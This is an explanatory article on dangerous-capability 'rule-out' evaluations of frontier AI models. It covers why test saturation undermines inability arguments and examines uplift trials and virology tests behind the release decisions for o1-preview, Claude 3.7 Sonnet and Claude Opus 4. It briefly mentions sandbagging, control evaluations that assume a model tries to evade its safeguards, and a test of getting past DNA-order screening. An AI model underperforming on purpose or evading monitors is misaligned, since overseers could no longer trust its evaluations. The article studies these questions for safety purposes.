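# Saturated rule-out evaluations and the turn to precautionary safeguards at AI developers

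## What a rule-out evaluation is and what it can show

A rule-out evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model on which a low score is evidence that the model lacks a particular dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. From 2023 onward, the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, relied on low scores on these tests to justify releasing new models with only ordinary protections. In 2025 the strongest models began to do well on the tests. That May, Anthropic released a model, Claude Opus 4, under stronger safeguards while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Other developers later made similar decisions. Whether this was sensible caution or a sign that a theory of evaluation was missing depends largely on what a test score can establish.

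### From thresholds to safeguards

The tests matter because of written policies that developers impose on themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three contain capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined capabilities at which a developer deems additional safety measures necessary. Work continues as before until a model reaches a threshold, and after that only with the extra measures in place. According to the same paper, policies are written around capability, even though the real worry is risk, because capability is easier to evaluate.

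The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in the month of Claude Opus 4's release grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse harmful requests and security that would stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added defences against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers. The weights are the model's numerical parameters, and a thief who had them could run the model without its protections. The ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's framework has levels named High and Critical that serve a similar purpose.

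The 2025 policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. To stay at ASL-2, the company had to map the plausible attacks, find strong evidence that the model lacked the skills for them, show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from it, and forecast how scores might rise before the next round of testing. If it could not do this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A developer that could not tell whether its model was dangerous would therefore act the same way as one that knew it was. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule the risk out.

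### Why developers test something easier

Nobody can measure the threshold directly, because that would mean giving the model to people who want to commit mass murder and seeing how far they get. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), note that such a test would be dangerous and suggest safe "proxy tasks" that reflect whether a model could do the dangerous task. Differences between attackers also complicate testing. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an essay series from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that the same model creates very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme, because each already has different parts of what the attack requires. A model can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but an attacker would still need centrifuges.

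*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for turning a feared cyberattack into something a developer can measure. The developer starts with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in the software of critical infrastructure. It picks the easiest such scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. It then chooses tasks that it can grade safely, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Finally, it measures how well people of different skill levels do on those tasks without the model. If the non-expert using the model still does worse than an unaided cybersecurity apprentice, the developer can claim that the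 model gives no worrying help in that scenario.

Anthropic's threshold for autonomous AI research has the same structure. The 2025 policy sets it at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Under the policy, Anthropic can rule out that ability by showing that a model fails at an earlier milestone, a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, because a model that cannot complete a day's programming alone is not close to replacing the researcher.

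Some proxies are sets of questions, some are long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, and others involve people. An uplift trial is a type of experiment that the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) classes as a controlled trial. One group works on a task with an advanced model, another works without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Developers often give it as a ratio, so 2× means the assisted group scored twice as high. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model in open-ended conversation and give a judgment instead of a score. When biosecurity specialists did this with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set no fixed threshold and asked them whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

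### The argument from a low score

The reasoning behind a rule-out test is that a dangerous model would pass the proxy, so a model that fails it is not dangerous. A developer that releases a model on this ground is making an inability argument, which Goemans and colleagues call the simplest and best understood argument for a model's safety. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute find that developers implicitly assume a slightly weaker version in their safety plans, that a model is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities if evaluators cannot get it to do well on the proxy tasks.

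The argument depends mainly on its first premise, which is plausible only when the proxy is easier than the harm. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Luca Righetti, a researcher who has written several critiques of developers' biological tests, asks whether each of OpenAI's tests is clearly easier than helping a novice and whether the model clearly fails it. A test can rule out the harm only if both answers are yes. A model might fail a doctoral examination in virology and still be able to talk an amateur through a known recipe, so failing the examination would not rule out that kind of help.

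A model that passes the test is not necessarily dangerous, just as someone who can name the bones of the hand is not necessarily able to operate on one. The test is easy compared with causing the harm, so failing it is convincing evidence that a model lacks the ability, but passing it is not convincing evidence that the model has it. Righetti calls this a "weird one-directionality" in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, which he first posted in August 2024. He thinks it would persist even if a developer ran an uplift trial in a working laboratory and found that the model helped, because sceptics could reply that terrorists seldom have a proper laboratory and must also obtain materials and plan an attack.

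Clymer and colleagues argue instead that it is easy to show that a model has a dangerous capability, since it need only succeed at an array of proxy tasks, and hard to show that it lacks one, since a model may not reveal what it can do. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Success at a task proves ability at that task, but how much it proves about a real attack depends on how much of the attack the task covers, and Righetti's criticism is that the existing tasks covered too little. A test that resembled a real attack closely enough would be a rule-in evaluation, meaning that a high score would be evidence that the model has the capability.

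### Three zones on one scale

A single test can have one threshold for ruling a capability in and another for ruling it out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. Its example, a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, has only a rule-out threshold, set at the 60% that science undergraduates average. A model that scores below this almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence of that skill, and the developer needs to run further tests.

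In its Claude Opus 4 evaluation, Anthropic set two thresholds for a set of long virology tasks. A score under 50% ruled the ASL-3 capability out, a score over 80% ruled it in, and anything in between called for additional evaluation. A score of 65% would show only that this test had not settled whether the model has the capability, not that the model is "moderately dangerous". If no other evidence settles the question, the policy's default is to apply the safeguards.

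Someone has to judge where to draw the lines, and that person may have an interest in the outcome. According to Goemans and colleagues, one way a safety argument of this type can fail is through commercial pressure to pick tasks that the model does badly on. Fixing the lines in advance helps with that, and so does a safety buffer, which means setting the line low enough to allow for ability that the testers failed to bring out. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice for developers, recommends such a buffer.

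### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how quickly a useful test can turn into a useless one. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% probability that a new model is dangerous, that a dangerous model passes the proxy 95% of the time, and that a harmless model *fails* it 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger after a fail:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.860 ≈ 0.6%

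Out of 1,000 such models, 860 would fail, and five of those would be dangerous, so a failure is a reasonable basis for release. A pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 68%. A rule-out evaluation can therefore provide evidence in both directions, as long as harmless models rarely pass.

Then models in general improve. They get better at answering questions about laboratory protocols, as they get better at nearly everything, and harmless models now pass 90% of the time. The test has not changed, and dangerous models still pass it at the old rate. After a pass, the probability of danger is:

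(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 10.5%

If a developer put the probability that a model has the dangerous capability at 10% before the test, a pass would leave it at about 10%. A starting estimate of 40% would rise to about 41%. After such a pass, a developer's decision whether to switch on safeguards therefore rests almost entirely on what it believed beforehand. A fail would still be informative, since it would lower an estimate of 10% to about 5%, but fewer than one model in ten would now fail.

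### Elicitation

The example used a 95% pass rate for dangerous models. That rate depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. If poor elicitation let only half of dangerous models pass, and the other figures in the first calculation stayed the same, a model that failed would still have about a 5.5% chance of being dangerous, roughly nine times the earlier figure.

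Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. They cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

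Taken strictly, that conclusion would invalidate every inability argument. But they also grant that for misuse, testers need only consider what people could get out of the model, and that testers can probably outdo amateurs at this. The CBRN threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, so a low score is easiest to defend there. It is much harder to defend when the potential misuser is a state with its own specialists and data, or if the model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

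### Two events called saturation

People use "saturated" to describe a test in two senses. It can mean that models score above the rule-out threshold, so the developer can no longer use the test to rule out a dangerous capability. It can also mean that models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test no longer distinguishes one model from the next.

A model can cross a test's rule-out threshold long before it nears the maximum score. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, combines text with images and gives credit only to an answer that selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Human experts average 22.1% on it, and Anthropic used that average as its threshold. By May 2025 it considered the test saturated, because even an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the experts. But a model that scores 30% is still far from the maximum,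 so the test can keep tracking progress. It could also have a rule-in threshold if someone could make the case that a score of 80% meant real help to an attacker. Once every model scores close to 100%, the test can no longer serve either purpose. Neither crossing the threshold nor nearing 100% shows that a model is dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* makes the same point about models that saturate these benchmarks.

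When a model scores too high on a test to rule out a dangerous capability, developers usually respond with a harder test. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes companies increasing the difficulty as newer models pass the older tests. Harder tests can keep ruling out danger for a while, but not indefinitely. Once a test is as hard as causing the harm it stands in for, a dangerous model may fail it too, so a low score no longer rules out the danger.

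## 2023 to early 2025: low scores as the case for release

In 2023 a developer hardly needed thresholds to argue that its models could not cause a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the separate organisation METR, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could gain resources on their own and evade human control. Beth Barnes of ARC wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* that current systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, though this could change quickly. By the autumn of 2024 models were closer to that level of capability, and developers were using the results of individual tests to make the same argument.

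### How OpenAI cleared o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the first of a series of models that reason at length before they answer. Under its Preparedness Framework at the time, the company could deploy a model only if the model rated "medium" or lower, with safety measures in place, in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* rates the model low for cybersecurity and autonomy and medium for CBRN weapons and persuasion, which was enough for release.

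The cybersecurity rating had a wide margin. OpenAI tested the model on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, with twelve attempts at each. The final version solved 43% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 7.3% of the professional ones, and most of its solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. Its low score on the professional challenges made it a good candidate for an inability argument.

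The outside testers were less comfortable about autonomy. METR had access to o1-preview for six days and found that it did no better on long computer tasks than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities, because small changes to the scaffolding had raised its scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. OpenAI released the model three days after METR's testing ended.

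The biological case was the weakest. A medium rating meant that the model could help existing experts, and a high rating meant that it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a known threat. OpenAI argued that someone with so little training would also need hands-on laboratory skills, which its models could not replace. It was developing a laboratory test of this with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before the test was finished. In the meantime it relied on three multiple-choice tests, which Luca Righetti examined one by one in his critique for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

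The first, ProtocolQA, tests whether the solver can find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. The final o1-preview scored 81%, against about 79% for human experts with access to Google. (The 75% that Transformer reported came from a near-final version.) On the second, a test of the unwritten knowledge involved in building pathogens, a near-final version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. Only the third, Cloning Scenarios, which covers multi-step experiments with pieces of DNA, showed a clear gap between the model and experts. On its 41 questions, the near-final model scored 39.4%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing, so it trailed the experts by about eight questions.

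Cloning Scenarios was also the test least related to the harm. The research organisation FutureHouse built it to test whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and some weapons involve no cloning. A novice might also score higher with the model than the model did alone. In an earlier OpenAI test on long biology questions, novices with only the internet scored 20–30% and novices with GPT-4o scored 50–70%, although OpenAI later reported a score of about zero for GPT-4o by itself. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests. Righetti could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

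A developer can handle a thin margin by forecasting how long it will last. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had found that Claude 3 triggered none of its hard CBRN tests, but it estimated a 30% chance that the model would cross an internal warning line within three months. Crossing that line would have required the company to build harder tests. OpenAI published no such forecast for o1-preview.

### How fast the tests filled up

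The public science tests of this period stayed useful for only months. GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of graduate-level questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, and both OpenAI and Anthropic used it as one sign of biological ability. On its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts experts with doctorates at 65% and skilled non-experts with web access at 34%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year* lists Claude 2 (July 2023) at 35%, about the same as the non-experts, and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) at 47%. OpenAI then reported 78% for o1, against just under 70% for experts it had recruited itself. An article reposted by Human Progress as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* called o1 the first language model to beat such experts on these questions. Epoch AI's figure for o1-preview is only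 50%, which shows how much a score can depend on the model version and on who runs the test. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because the best ones score about 95%, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, in July 2024. GPT-4o scored 57% on ProtocolQA, and two months after publication o1-preview had outscored the experts. On BioLP-bench, which also tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 17%, o1-preview 36% and experts an estimated 38%. Progress then seems to have levelled off. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports 78% on ProtocolQA for o3, a later OpenAI model, and 34% on BioLP-bench for its smaller sibling o4-mini. Neither test was saturated, but a developer could no longer cite either as a test its model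 clearly failed.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was designed to be harder. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on problems from their own experiments. One of the test's authors described a typical question to Andrew Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*: a researcher has been growing a particular virus in a particular type of cell, something has gone wrong, and the solver must pick the most likely cause. The answers are supposed to depend on practical knowledge that people learn from each other in the lab and can't find through a web search.

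To get a human baseline, the researchers gave experts questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review. The experts averaged only 22.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and o3 scored 43.8%. According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue announcing *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, all but one of the leading models beat the experts, and o3 did better than 94% of them on questions in their own fields.

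When the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) results were published in April 2025, a ten-month-old model had already passed the expert average. If that average had been the rule-out threshold, the VCT could not have cleared a leading model even on the day it came out, although its questions had been made harder for people. A separate dispute arose later in 2025 over whether a model that outscores virologists on such questions can help an attacker.

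The AI Frontiers commentary, written by a co-author of the VCT report, argued that developers were raising their thresholds so far that a working virologist, whose skills are plainly enough to do harm, could score too low to count as a concern. It also gave a reason for precaution that holds even if the tests are good. A developer needs months to decide what a model should refuse, collect examples, and build and test filters, so if it waits for proof of danger before starting, the model will be in public use without protection in the meantime.

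### The forecasts of early 2025

Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer early in 2025 that developers were implicitly relying on low scores as evidence that their models were safe. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research works on containing untrustworthy models, predicted that such "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

Both expected tests of safeguards to replace tests of ability. Chan thought developers would stop arguing that a model cannot do dangerous things and start arguing that it cannot do them while people are watching it closely. The evidence would then come from testing the countermeasures, for example whether the model refuses dangerous requests or whether a second model catches the ones that get through. Shlegeris was developing control evaluations, which start from the assumption that the model itself is trying to get past its safeguards. Human testers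 play the hostile model and look for strategies that would work. He compared this to a bank, which assumes that a few of its tellers will be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal.

Neither approach was ready. Chan said the field was "not at all" prepared, and Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had written the previous August that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the day. The funder Open Philanthropy put more hope in better measurement, and wanted tests that would resist saturation and could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks. A developer can pursue both safeguards and better tests, but it has to show that the safeguards hold against people determined to get around them, and if it waits for a decisive test, it may have no evidence to guide it in the meantime.

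Barnett and Thiergart had questioned another assumption, that a developer will see warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives. A model might acquire the dangerous ability at the same time as the milder one meant to serve as a warning, or the dangerous one might appear between two rounds of testing. Either way, the developer would have no time to prepare. Anthropic's next release tested this assumption, because Anthropic had to decide both whether the model was safe and how much warning the company had received.

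### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its baseline ASL-2 safeguards. The biological results in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* were mixed:

| Test | Result | Standard for comparison | Did it help to rule out ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: planning how to acquire a bioweapon | About 2.1× | 2.8× or less is acceptable | Yes |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | Matching or beating experts on 27 | Yes |
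| Expert red-teaming | Critical errors that would prevent success | Experts' judgment | Yes |
| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | Unsettled |
| VCT | Above the human baseline | Expert level across all subfields | No |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human level on all four | No, Anthropic dropped it as a rule-out test |

The uplift trial was a large part of the case for release. Participants had twelve hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others also with a version of the model that had no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score rose from 24% to 50% among outside participants and from 27% to 57% among Anthropic employees. To reach 2.8×, the assisted groups would have had to average about 67% and 76%, so both fell clearly short.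 The result is less clear-cut on the absolute scale that Anthropic had also fixed in advance, on which an average of 80% indicated ASL-3 capability and a score below 50% suggested several wrong key steps, because the assisted groups' averages neither reached 80% nor fell below 50%.

The ratio also could not have exceeded about 4×, even if every assisted participant had produced a perfect plan, because the unassisted groups averaged 24% and 27%. Anthropic's threat analysis associated significant additional risk with an uplift of 5× in a realistic trial, and the company applied similar figures to this written exercise to be cautious. The trial could therefore help rule the capability out, but no result could have met the 5× standard for showing that the model had it.

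One participant scored 91%, yet Anthropic found that nobody in either trial had produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. That was probably the best evidence for release, since a single bad step can make an otherwise good plan fail. But this evidence depends on graders recognising which mistakes would be fatal, and the red-teaming depended on the same kind of judgment. The only automated biology tests with published scores could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in the model.

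Autonomy was more straightforward. The model solved 23% of a set of hard programming problems, below Anthropic's threshold of 50%. On a task that involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file, it succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, or 13%, against a threshold of 20%. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026) treats such a claim as a one-sided hypothesis test, in which a developer must show from the number of attempts and successes that the true success rate is below the threshold. The second result does not show this, because a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would succeed four times or fewer about a quarter of the time. The programming result was strong enough that the conclusion about autonomy depended little on the second task, but a low score from a few dozen attempts is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests.

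At Anthropic, one internal team usually writes up the evidence and a second criticises it, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. This time the first results were complicated enough that the teams went through several rounds. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. In the same passage, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and said it was speeding up work on classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. By then, OpenAI was describing its own models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats.

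There was a warning period, contrary to what Barnett and Thiergart had feared, but it lasted only three months. Anthropic used it to decide, after the launch, to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, as it later explained in its report on the ASL-3 safeguards.

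## May 2025: the tests that could not clear Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released its next two models together, Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the same biological tests and thresholds for both models, so readers can see how these led to different decisions.

The company set out to rule out ASL-4 for both models, but ASL-3 only for Sonnet 4. Launching Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 depended on low scores, but launching Opus 4 did not, because the company had already committed to stronger protections for its next most advanced model.

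Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions, which have no safety training and do not refuse dangerous requests. The people making the decision received the scores of every version, while the published figures mostly describe the final models. Nearly all the published evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on a US Department of Energy agency that shares only general results.

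| Test | Threshold for ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more is significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
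| DNA-screening test | Two requirements met together | Not met | Not met |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Nearing human level |
| Expert red-teaming | Experts' judgment | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, too little to matter |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 fell on the same side of the threshold on every test except the first long virology task, where only Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold.

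### The uplift trial

The design was close to February's. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude, and Deloitte graded the plans. Each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through two outside contractors. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53× was below the 2.8× threshold, but Anthropic still judged it too close to rule ASL-3 out. The margin was small, since the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70% or the control group had averaged 22.5%. The control group had nine people, so its average would have fallen that far if one person's plan had scored about 22 points lower.

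The upper threshold was again impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that it required a score of 125%. Anthropic also gives this threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This presumably means the 80% average score it had set for the earlier trial, since a gain of 80 points on a baseline of 25% is also impossible. The Opus 4 group was 17 points short of 80%.

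As in February, every participant made at least one critical failure. That finding had counted in favour of releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, but it was not enough for Opus 4. One reason may be the number of failures, since a plan with fewer critical failures still fails but leaves its author less to fix. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, reports that people using the Claude 4 models wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures than the control group did.

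Writing a plan also doesn't show that someone can carry it out in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no uplift, but even the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, so the company thought a lack of hands-on skill might hold novices back less than many people assume. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to support firm conclusions either way.

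### How much nine people can show

Anthropic did not publish a margin of error for the uplift ratio. The calculation below estimates one from the published averages, assuming nine people in each group. It uses logarithms so that ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1. It first assumes that "± 13%" is a standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around their average.

Standard error of each average: 13 / √9 ≈ 4.33 points

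Standard error of the log ratio: √((4.33 / 63)² + (4.33 / 25)²) ≈ 0.186

95% interval: ln 2.53 ± 1.96 × 0.186 ≈ 0.93 ± 0.37, which converts back to about 1.8× to 3.6×

The interval contains the threshold of 2.8, so the trial could not show that Opus 4's true uplift was below it. With no other information about the model, there would be roughly a 29% chance that its true uplift was above the threshold.

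Anthropic never defines the ± sign in the trial results. It could also stand for a standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average itself, or for the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The interval depends heavily on the choice:

| Meaning of ± | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8× to 3.6× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| 95% margin | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
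| Standard error | 0.8× to 7.6× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

The standard-error reading is hard to believe. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39. On a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 25, the largest possible standard deviation is about 46, which requires everyone to score either 0 or 100. Nearly everyone in the control group would therefore have had to write either a worthless plan or a nearly perfect one.

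It is harder to tell whether the ± is a margin of error or a standard deviation, and the published text is not conclusive. Anthropic uses ± for a margin of error elsewhere in the same document, in its figures for how often the models refuse harmful requests. But a standard deviation is the most likely meaning here, because it fits the results of the February trial. The Anthropic employees who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that trial averaged 57% ± 20%, and one scored 91%. If 20 points is a standard deviation, that score is 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is about what the best of nine or ten people would usually score.

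How the figures are read matters for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, whose three intervals all contain the 2.8 threshold. If the figures are standard deviations, Sonnet 4's whole interval lies below 2.8, and the chance that its true uplift exceeds the threshold is about 1 in 200. On that reading, the trial ruled out the capability for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, which matches Anthropic's decision. The company gives no sign of having reasoned this way, and wrote only that the Opus 4 result was "sufficiently close" to the threshold.

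With the same averages and standard deviations, Anthropic would have needed about 117 people in each group to bring the top of the interval for Opus 4 down to 2.8. With nine per group, the measured ratio would have had to be about 1.9 or lower. In practice, the threshold was therefore stricter than 2.8× for a developer that wanted to be confident of being under it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of 4.33 points is large relative to an average of 25. Both ratios depend on that group's score, so comparing the two models directly is more reliable than comparing either with the threshold. The Opus 4 group scored 1.5 times as high as the Sonnet 4 group, with an interval of about 1.2 to 1.9 if the reported errors are standard deviations. The trial gives good evidence that Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did, but much weaker evidence about whether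 it helped them beyond the threshold.

Besides sampling error, a change in marking complicates the comparison with the threshold. Deloitte had revised its marking scheme since February, and the new scheme reduced the uplift measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 2.1× to 1.53×. Anthropic kept the threshold at 2.8×. If the revision lowered every ratio by the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5× under the old scheme, well over the threshold, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3×, still under it. This conversion is crude, since the new scheme may treat strong plans differently from weak ones. But a threshold chosen for one marking scheme is not necessarily equivalent under another, and the drop of more than a quarter in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is larger than the gap between Opus 4's 2.53× and the threshold.

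### The long virology tasks

The long virology tasks test whether a model can complete a many-step process with software tools. Anthropic developed two of them with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. A model succeeds only if it gets every step right. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.72 on the second, compared with 0.55 and 0.635 for Sonnet 4.

The 0.83 is above the 80% threshold Anthropic had set for ruling in the ASL-3 capability. Taken at face value, it is positive evidence that Opus 4 had the capability, and the only such evidence from any automated test. Anthropic does not remark on this. It writes that the two results increased its concern, but its overall judgment was that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 capability threshold.

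The restraint may be justified. The score on the first task is a "max of 5", the best of five attempts, and the score on the second is a "pass@5", which usually means a model gets credit if any of five attempts succeeds. Anthropic does not state whether the 50% and 80% thresholds apply to a best attempt or a typical one, or whether a model has to pass 80% on both tasks. A best-of-five score also overstates a model's usefulness if the person using it cannot tell which attempt is right. Anthropic made this argument about another test, where it preferred the average score to the best of 30 attempts because an attacker could not check the answers. It did not discuss the issue when it reported the best attempts on the long virology tasks.

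For Sonnet 4, the threshold that mattered was 50%, because Anthropic was trying to rule the capability out. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic commented, however, that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold of 80%, which is true but does not clear the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) goes further, saying that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". That is hard to reconcile with a score 13.5 points above the rule-out threshold, unless "thresholds of concern" means only the rule-in thresholds.

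The scoring seems to have changed here too. In February, Anthropic reported 69.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a single task of this kind. In May, it reported 55% and 63.5% for Sonnet 4 on two tasks and described it as slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both. These reports are consistent only if the tasks or the scoring had changed, yet the thresholds were still 50% and 80%.

### Tests with questions and fixed answers

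Anthropic could no longer use the Virology Capabilities Test to clear Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower, but all three were above the expert average. Since February, Anthropic had also changed the threshold from expert level in every subfield to the average expert score, which is easier to reach and therefore more cautious. Both new models exceeded this threshold, so it could not distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, which Anthropic was about to clear.

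The clearest low score came on the 33 bioweapons knowledge questions, which Deloitte staff wrote. Experts compared the models' answers with those given in the summer of 2024 by people with different levels of training. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the expert answers on 17 questions, ten short of the threshold, which on paper is a comfortable rule-out for both. But Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because they depended on human graders. Its own figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet vary slightly, from 17 questions in the February document to 18 in the May document, though that difference is trivial next to a gap of ten. A more serious problem is that Opus 4 did no better here than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than the older model, even though it was clearly stronger in the uplift trial. Either this kind of knowledge had stopped improving or the test was not picking up the improvement.

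SecureBio supplied a test on getting past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. It covers ten biological agents, and a model reaches the threshold if it meets two requirements for at least one agent. Every model met one requirement or the other, but none met both. This helps rule out the capability, although the test may not stay useful for long because models can already meet each requirement separately.

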